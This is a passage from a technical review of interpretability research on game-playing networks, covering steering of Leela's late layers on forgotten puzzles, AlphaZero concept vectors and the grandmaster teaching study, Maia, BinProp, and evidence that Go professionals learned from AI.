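preference = Σ p(m) × [c(after move m) − c(before)]

summed over all legal moves, where p(m) is the probability the lens gives the move at that layer. Suppose an attacking move lowers the player's king safety by 0.4 and a quiet move raises it by 0.2 (invented numbers). A layer that gives them 70% and 30% has a preference of −0.22, and one that gives them 20% and 80% has a preference of +0.08. Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the enemy king. Late layers shifted towards protecting their own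 king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers steered the network. They calculated which direction in a layer's activations most increases how strongly the final policy favors a concept, then added or subtracted that direction on all 64 squares. The best setting reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats by subtracting, at layer 13, a vector half as long as that layer's typical activations.

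On the general set, the share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. After removing 53 puzzles that appeared in both sets, the researchers applied the same setting to the larger forgotten set, which they had not used to choose that setting. The network recovered 71.7% of those puzzles. Random directions did much less on the general set, so disturbance alone does not explain the improvement.

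The experiment shows that late preferences can suppress a winning move, but the evidence that these are preferences for "safety" is weaker. Stockfish's concepts are stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and they describe the board after a single move. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The late layers had no solution to override in those puzzles, so the vector must do more than prevent overriding. It may make forcing moves more likely, which helps because many puzzle solutions are forcing.

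The researchers checked this explanation by measuring how well each of 31 concepts distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related concepts worked clearly better than this relationship predicts, so a preference for certain kinds of move is probably only part of the explanation. Nobody has identified the weights in the last feed-forward part that produce the preference.

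### What the network's training would have asked for

The policy head learns to predict the visits of a tree search, so the search itself might have given more visits to the quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the original self-play search on every forgotten puzzle. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have favored the correct move.

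The last layer is still useful in general. Its policy was closer to the search's target than layer 13's in over 90% of solved puzzles, though layer 13's was closer in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles. A preference that improves the policy in most positions can make it worse in the few where a sacrifice works, and training corrects this only if it includes enough such positions.

Search usually corrects the mistake if it can examine enough positions. With a budget of eight positions, the engine found 53.7% of the forgotten solutions using the normal policy and 75.3% using layer 13's. With 2,048 positions, both versions found over 99%. The comparison also answers a doubt about the logit lens, which reads layer 13 through a head trained only on the output of layer 14. However we interpret the resulting preferences, search can use them to find winning moves sooner.

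### Ideas that a network represents but does not play

Work on strategic innovations usually starts from moves that a program played. The forgotten puzzles show that this approach can miss sound, unconventional moves that a network represents but gives a low probability in its output. The retrained output layers of Maia-2 gave similar evidence, since they could find better moves using activations from which the original network blundered.

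A researcher could use the lens to look for such moves by running many positions through a network and collecting moves that rank first at layer 12 or 13 but not in the output. The search should exclude early layers, because the top-ranked moves there are often just captures. The usual checks for soundness and surprise would then shorten the list. For each remaining move, the researcher could use patching to test whether the late-layer preference depends on future moves or on a simpler pattern.

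It is unclear how often this would succeed. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but they ran the patching and steering experiments on only one. There is some independent support from BT4, another Leela network, which missed a mate in one until researchers removed a feature for a defensive pawn. Both cases suggest that Leela networks can undervalue attacks, but they don't show that the same mechanism is responsible or that Go networks behave the same way.

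The bigger gap is between puzzles and strategy. Lichess puzzles come from games between people, and their solutions are mostly short, forced tactics that a good player can verify once shown the line. AlphaZero's quiet Qc1 begins a long regrouping, so there is no single third move whose landing square a researcher could patch. They could instead take several continuations from the search tree and test the squares that most of them share, extending Cruz's comparison of two lines. The lens avoids this problem because it needs only the first move. But this network's late layers shift towards quiet play, so they may suppress bold sacrifices far more often than quiet innovations like Qc1.

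## Testing whether the idea is new and whether people can learn it

A network may choose a move because of an idea that every club player already knows. To call the idea an innovation, a researcher also needs evidence that people lacked it and can use it once they are shown it. Schut and colleagues looked for both kinds of evidence. They found concept vectors in AlphaZero by comparing good and bad lines, filtered the vectors against human games, and then gave four grandmasters positions selected using the remaining vectors.

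### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and ran them all through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they put the activations into two tables, one for AlphaZero's games and one for human games, with one row per position. The rank of a table is the smallest number of patterns that can be combined to produce all its rows. If every row is a mixture of the same three patterns, the rank is at most 3, no matter how many rows there are. The researchers use rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts in the games.

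| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of main body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 (value head) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 (value head) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games need 412 more directions than human games, about 5% more. The human games have a slightly higher rank at the input, so the researchers conclude that AlphaZero's games don't need more directions simply because their positions are more varied. They take the difference as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack.

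The input ranks are weaker evidence than they seem because they can miss new combinations of familiar facts. Suppose the input records only whether White has a bishop on d3 and a queen on h5. The human games contain positions with only one of these pieces in place, (1, 0) and (0, 1), while AlphaZero's games also contain a position with both, (1, 1). That row is the sum of the other two, so both sets of inputs have rank 2. Now suppose a layer adds a third number that is 1 only when both pieces are present. The human rows become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), still rank 2, but AlphaZero's games add (1, 1, 1), which raises their rank to 3. The increase in rank comes entirely from which positions occurred, so people might understand the combination perfectly well.

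The same network also produced both tables, so the human table shows how AlphaZero represents human positions, not what people know. Comparing tables from two sets of human games, such as games from different decades, would help. If the ranks of those tables also differed by several hundred, the difference of 412 would not be evidence of superhuman knowledge.

### The novelty score

The researchers also used the tables to score individual vectors. A method called singular value decomposition gives each table a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the table they account for. For a concept vector v and the first k directions from each table, the score is

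novelty = ‖v − best fit from human directions‖² − ‖v − best fit from AlphaZero directions‖²

A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector more accurately. The researchers used the same k for both tables, since otherwise the table with the higher rank would have an advantage, and they kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried. (The printed formula takes the directions from the wrong part of the decomposition. With one row per position, they are the columns of V, not U.)

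In an invented example, a layer has three activations. The first two directions from human games are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first two from AlphaZero's games are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0).

| Concept vector | k | Human error | AlphaZero error | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | +0.28 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2 | 0.64 | 0 | +0.64 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
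| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 2 | 0.36 | 0 | +0.36 |

The filter keeps the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) and rejects (0.8, 0, 0.6), which fails when k is 1.

This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the test with a student network. That test had already removed 97.6% of the candidates, so about 17 in every 1,000 passed both.

Most of the vectors that reached the novelty filter passed it, but they may have had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to lines from AlphaZero's games. The vectors therefore probably rely on activations that are common in those games. To check this, someone could fit vectors for familiar concepts, such as knight outposts, to positions from AlphaZero's games. If those vectors also passed, the filter would be detecting where the positions came from.

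### Rare positions and new ideas

Positions that people rarely reach can still be easy for them to understand. Grandmasters usually resign after losing a queen for nothing, so their games contain few positions that follow such a loss, but any beginner can see who is winning. The filter might also make the opposite error and discard a concept that is new to people, because AlphaZero's activations for human games could contain an idea that nobody played.

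Schut and colleagues use "super-human knowledge" to mean either knowledge people don't have or new ways of reasoning with knowledge they do have. Most of their examples, including 9.Bg5, fit the second meaning better. They suggest that AlphaZero treats different concepts as relevant to a position than people do. Human players learn rules such as developing their pieces and getting the king to safety, and these rules may stop them from considering a good plan.

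A new combination of known ideas can still be a strategic innovation, but a researcher should show that strong players know the parts and rarely put them together. A researcher who claims to have found a new idea should instead show that known concepts, including their interactions, fail to explain the network's preference.

The graph that Schut and colleagues built to relate their vectors to known concepts has too many links to show which of these they found. After the researchers removed 580 near-duplicates, 791 vectors remained, with 180,609 links between them. That is 29% of all possible links, or about 228 per vector. A link to a familiar concept is therefore weak evidence that a vector can be reduced to that concept.

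### Networks that imitate people

A more direct test of novelty is to check what people would play in the same position, which the Maia networks can estimate for players of different strengths. A researcher could give Maia one of AlphaZero's positions and record the probability it assigns to AlphaZero's move at each rating. If that probability rose from 2% for weak players to 40% for strong ones, the move would probably depend on something people learn as they improve. A move whose probability stayed close to zero at every rating would be a better candidate for an innovation.

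Maia's ratings stop short of the world's best players. Maia-2 has 11 rating categories, and the highest covers everyone rated 2000 or above. Maia-3 accepts any rating k and mixes two learned vectors, giving the "weak" one a share of (5000 − k)/5000. That share is 86% at a rating of 700 and 50% at 2500. A researcher could enter 2800, but few players in the training games are likely to have such a rating, so the result would partly be extrapolation. Litman also notes that online ratings run higher than tournament ratings, so a 2500 rating online indicates a weaker player than the same rating in tournaments.

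A low probability from Maia doesn't show that people lack the idea behind a move. The November 2026 study by Jiao and colleagues showed that, at low ratings, Maia-2 represents known concepts that it fails to act on. Probes trained at one rating also worked well at the others. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find and strengthen features related to the concept that mattered in each position. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while the probes' accuracy hardly changed. Strengthening random features raised the share only to 16.3%.

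The study did not test human players, but some of them may make the same kind of mistake. If so, Maia's probability for a move measures how surprising the choice is, and players might still recognise the idea as soon as someone points it out. Looking inside Maia would not show whether weak players lack a concept either, because the same weights learned from players of every rating.

Litman's September 2026 study of Maia-3 identifies another problem with comparing activations across ratings. The shift towards deeper attention heads at higher ratings occurs for other moves as well as knight forks. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, it was about 0.52 layers for forks by pawns and rooks, and 0.21 to 0.32 layers even for blunders. A vector found in one layer at a low rating may therefore have its closest counterpart in another layer at a high rating. The shift was no larger for sacrifices than for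 other moves in the same positions, so it is not a general sign of unusual play.

Neither study tests whether a discovered concept is new to people, and it's unclear whether anyone has used these networks to test this. The experiment is feasible because DeepMind has published the positions it gave to the grandmasters. For Go, the rank and era settings of the network used in *Matilda* would allow a similar test.

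### Teaching four grandmasters

The most direct evidence about people comes from four players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. Schut and colleagues do not say which results belong to which player.

The grandmasters worked at home in three phases:

1. They had two hours to solve a set of puzzles, writing down their moves and their thoughts.
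2. They had one hour to study AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles. These included its main line and its second and third choices near the start of the search.
3. They had two hours to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody described the concepts to the players in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player gave the wrong reasoning for it in their notes.

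The researchers report scores as percentages, but readers can work out the number of correct answers. Each phase had 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. The totals of 36 and 48 therefore count all three phases, including the repeated puzzles in phase 2. The percentages confirm this. If the 36 puzzles covered only two phases, each phase would have 18, and no whole number of correct answers out of 18 gives the reported score of 42%, whereas 5 out of 12 does.

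| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Likely correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |
| Total | 25% | 46% | 13, then 24 of 52 |

The low scores in phase 1 are evidence that the moves were surprising, since some of the world's best players missed AlphaZero's choice in 39 of 52 puzzles. But they found the other 13 (25%) without any teaching. It would help to know how often the same players match AlphaZero in other complicated positions. If that were also about 25%, the concept vectors would not have selected unusually surprising moves.

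### Why the improvement is hard to interpret

The group answered 11 more puzzles correctly in phase 3. Five of those came from the first grandmaster, while the fourth improved by one. If all the answers were independent, a group improvement at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Without the first grandmaster, the figure is about 26%. It isn't fair to drop a participant for doing well, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on one person.

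The study also had no control group that solved the phase 3 puzzles without first studying AlphaZero's solutions, so any improvement may have come from easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied between puzzles. They could have controlled for this by giving half the players the phase 3 puzzles first.

Practice is another possible explanation. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster would know that the expected answer is often a quiet move or an unusual regrouping, and might start looking for such moves in every position. This would be useful, but it would not show that the player had learned a particular concept. To check for this, a second group could study AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then take the same test. The researchers made this kind of comparison when they taught student networks, but not when they taught people.

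The researchers explain that the puzzles took a lot of time, so to cover more concepts, they gave the players different sets. That makes sense for exploration, but it leaves very little data on each concept.

### Scoring by AlphaZero's choice

Scoring players against AlphaZero's move can underestimate or overestimate what they know. To check the puzzles, the researchers kept positions where AlphaZero's evaluation agreed with the results of further self-play and stayed consistent along the lines shown to the players. They also removed positions with solutions in endgame databases. But they did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, because that would have favoured tactical puzzles over strategic ones.

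As a result, some puzzles had several reasonable answers. In one drawn position, AlphaZero moved its rook to d1, but a grandmaster preferred to move the rook or king to e1. Schut and colleagues list this puzzle as a shortcoming of their selection method. In another puzzle, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to g4 and forced a draw. The grandmaster called the push "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves also held the draw and gave the opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero chooses moves assuming perfect replies, which gives it no reason to prefer those moves, so a player could disagree with it here without missing a concept.

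The scoring could also miss some of what the players learned. In phase 3, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, and the researchers marked those answers wrong. The researchers suggest that the players may have understood the concept but trusted familiar strategies more. A fairer method would use a separate engine to measure how much each chosen move worsens the player's position. It would also record whether the player considered AlphaZero's idea.

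### Concepts that players did and did not learn

The concept behind 9.Bg5 is the researchers' main example of successful teaching. The grandmaster who studied it found none of AlphaZero's four moves in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. One was a bishop move that forces a black rook to a passive square before White starts play on the other side of the board, and the other was a black bishop move that discourages White from advancing a pawn. This is consistent with the player having learned something, but a player with a 25% chance of solving each puzzle would solve at least two of four about a quarter of the time.

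Another concept involved gaining space while behind in material. In phase 1, the grandmaster correctly advanced a pawn to g4 but missed a later queen move in AlphaZero's plan. In phase 3, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to a4, with the plan of advancing it to a6 to weaken Black's pawns. The grandmaster rejected the push to a4 because a rook move seemed to let Black keep the extra material.

Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn this concept, and suggest that it may be inherently difficult or require more examples. A correct answer followed by a wrong one could also be ordinary variation, as could improvements on individual concepts. Four puzzles each time are too few to reliably distinguish a concept that is hard to teach from an unlucky set of puzzles.

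The players' comments provide some evidence about novelty that the scores don't. One grandmaster called a bishop move in AlphaZero's line "something new", and another comment described a pawn break as "not natural". But not all the comments suggest superhuman knowledge. In one puzzle, AlphaZero protected a pawn with the quiet move f3, while the grandmaster solving it sacrificed a bishop. After seeing AlphaZero's solution, the grandmaster called it "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

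*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* concludes that machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level. The study makes this plausible but doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from the discovered concepts.

Been Kim, one of the researchers, has since made this kind of teaching a focus of her work. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), she draws on the educational idea of a zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can do only with help. Its source is Grace Huckins's article *AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?*, published on 30 November 2026. The article says the grandmasters' comments suggest some explicit understanding, but that it's difficult to judge how complete that understanding was. It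 adds that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that researchers may not learn anything from complex scientific networks. Kim still wants to try. She has young children, and wants them to become experts in something and to keep their agency and the satisfaction of deep understanding.

### Explaining moves without opening the network

Researchers can also look for teachable ideas using only an engine's evaluations. Press and Golubev did this with BinProp, the October 2026 method that builds the stock of motifs used in their experiments with language models. A language model proposes a yes-or-no property of a position as a short program. BinProp tests it on 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad, and calculates

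Δ = share of good positions with the property − share of bad positions with it

For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones, so Δ is 0.56. BinProp keeps motifs whose Δ exceeds 0.01, but when two overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the larger Δ.

BinProp explains why one move is better than another by measuring how well each motif separates positions that follow the better move from positions that follow the weaker one. This gives a fit between 0 and 1, and BinProp ranks motifs by Δ × fit. The ranking favours common motifs, so a material lead with a fit of only 0.5 scores 0.28, while a rarer motif with a Δ of 0.05 can't score above 0.05 even with a perfect fit. This is reasonable for everyday explanations, but a strategic innovation is likely to be rare, so BinProp could rank it below a vague but familiar reason.

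The eight language models produced 192 motifs in total. Most of the collections include a material advantage and the bishop pair. Some motifs were unusual, such as one that compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves. Press and Golubev measured how unique a motif was by comparing it with the other models' motifs, but they did not test whether it was new to chess players.

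Fifteen titled chess masters compared BinProp's explanations with those from directly prompting the same language model. They preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. Two masters who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time. When all the masters who answered a question agreed, they chose BinProp in 74.6% of cases, but the confidence interval for that figure is even wider.

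The masters judged which explanation was better, whereas the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had to find moves in new positions. An explanation can sound convincing without helping anyone play. However, people can read a BinProp motif and check it on any board, while they have to work out the meaning of a concept vector from examples.

### What Go players learned from AI

Go provides evidence from far more people, because professionals have trained with strong engines for years. *Computers and chess masters* describes Choi and colleagues' finding that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free deep-learning engine appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

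The same article describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to such an engine and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This comparison makes it more likely that AI caused the improvement, although army service may affect a player's training in other ways.

Shin and colleagues (2023) found that after deep-learning engines became available, greater novelty in players' moves was associated with better decisions. This would fit with players learning new ideas from AI, but they may have memorised engine moves that were new to human games. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves increasingly matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program over 300 years of games. The match rose steeply after 2017, and copying could explain much of that rise.

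According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and colleagues argue that players do more than copy the engines, which also improve human reasoning and encourage players to innovate. In the strongest test, players would explain their choices in positions they could not have memorised. Phase 3 of the grandmaster study used new positions and asked for written thoughts, but it had only four participants.

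Cerioli and colleagues looked for a change in style rather than particular moves. Their October 2026 study treats groups of stones and contested areas as a network. Two parts of the board have a strong link if, by KataGo's estimate, adding a stone at random tends to change who is likely to control each of them. The study measures tension as the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. Tension is 0.4 for two parts joined by a link of 0.4, but 0.8 for three parts all joined by links of 0.4, because a change in one can affect both of the others.

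Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026. The rise does not seem to be a side effect of players getting stronger, since higher-ranked players' games have less tension. Modern professionals also have not adopted the habit, seen in computer tournament games, of playing far from the previous move. The researchers conclude that professionals have learned from AI to handle more unresolved areas at once.

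The timing supports only part of that conclusion. The rise began after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with Crazy Stone and other programs that used tree search, but those programs were much weaker than professionals. Something else may have started the rise, and AlphaGo and its successors may have sped it up. The study is observational, has no comparison group without access to AI, and does not identify a particular idea that players learned.

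### What internal access adds

None of these Go studies required looking inside a network. Professionals could learn by watching the engines play and comparing their own moves with the engines' suggestions. Evidence that an idea is new or that people can learn it has to come from people, no matter how researchers found the idea.

Access to AlphaZero's activations may help a coach group positions that share an idea but look different. Student networks learned more from positions chosen by a concept vector than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, which supports this, but random positions are a weak comparison. A coach without that access could choose positions where a strong engine finds a move to which Maia assigns a low probability, check the move with a second engine, and group the positions by their BinProp motifs. Schut and colleagues did not compare their vectors with positions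 selected this way.

For a direct comparison, researchers could divide players into three groups. The first would study positions chosen using a concept vector, the second would study equally difficult positions chosen from engine outputs, and the third would have no lesson. All three would then solve the same new puzzles. If the first group did best, access to the network's internals would have helped with teaching.

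Such a study would need many more players. Suppose 46% of answers were correct with concept vectors and 36% with the other lesson. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 375 independent answers per group, or about 31 grandmasters solving 12 puzzles each. Club players would be much easier to recruit, but they might benefit from ideas that grandmasters already know. Maia's predictions at high ratings could help exclude some of those ideas before the lessons.
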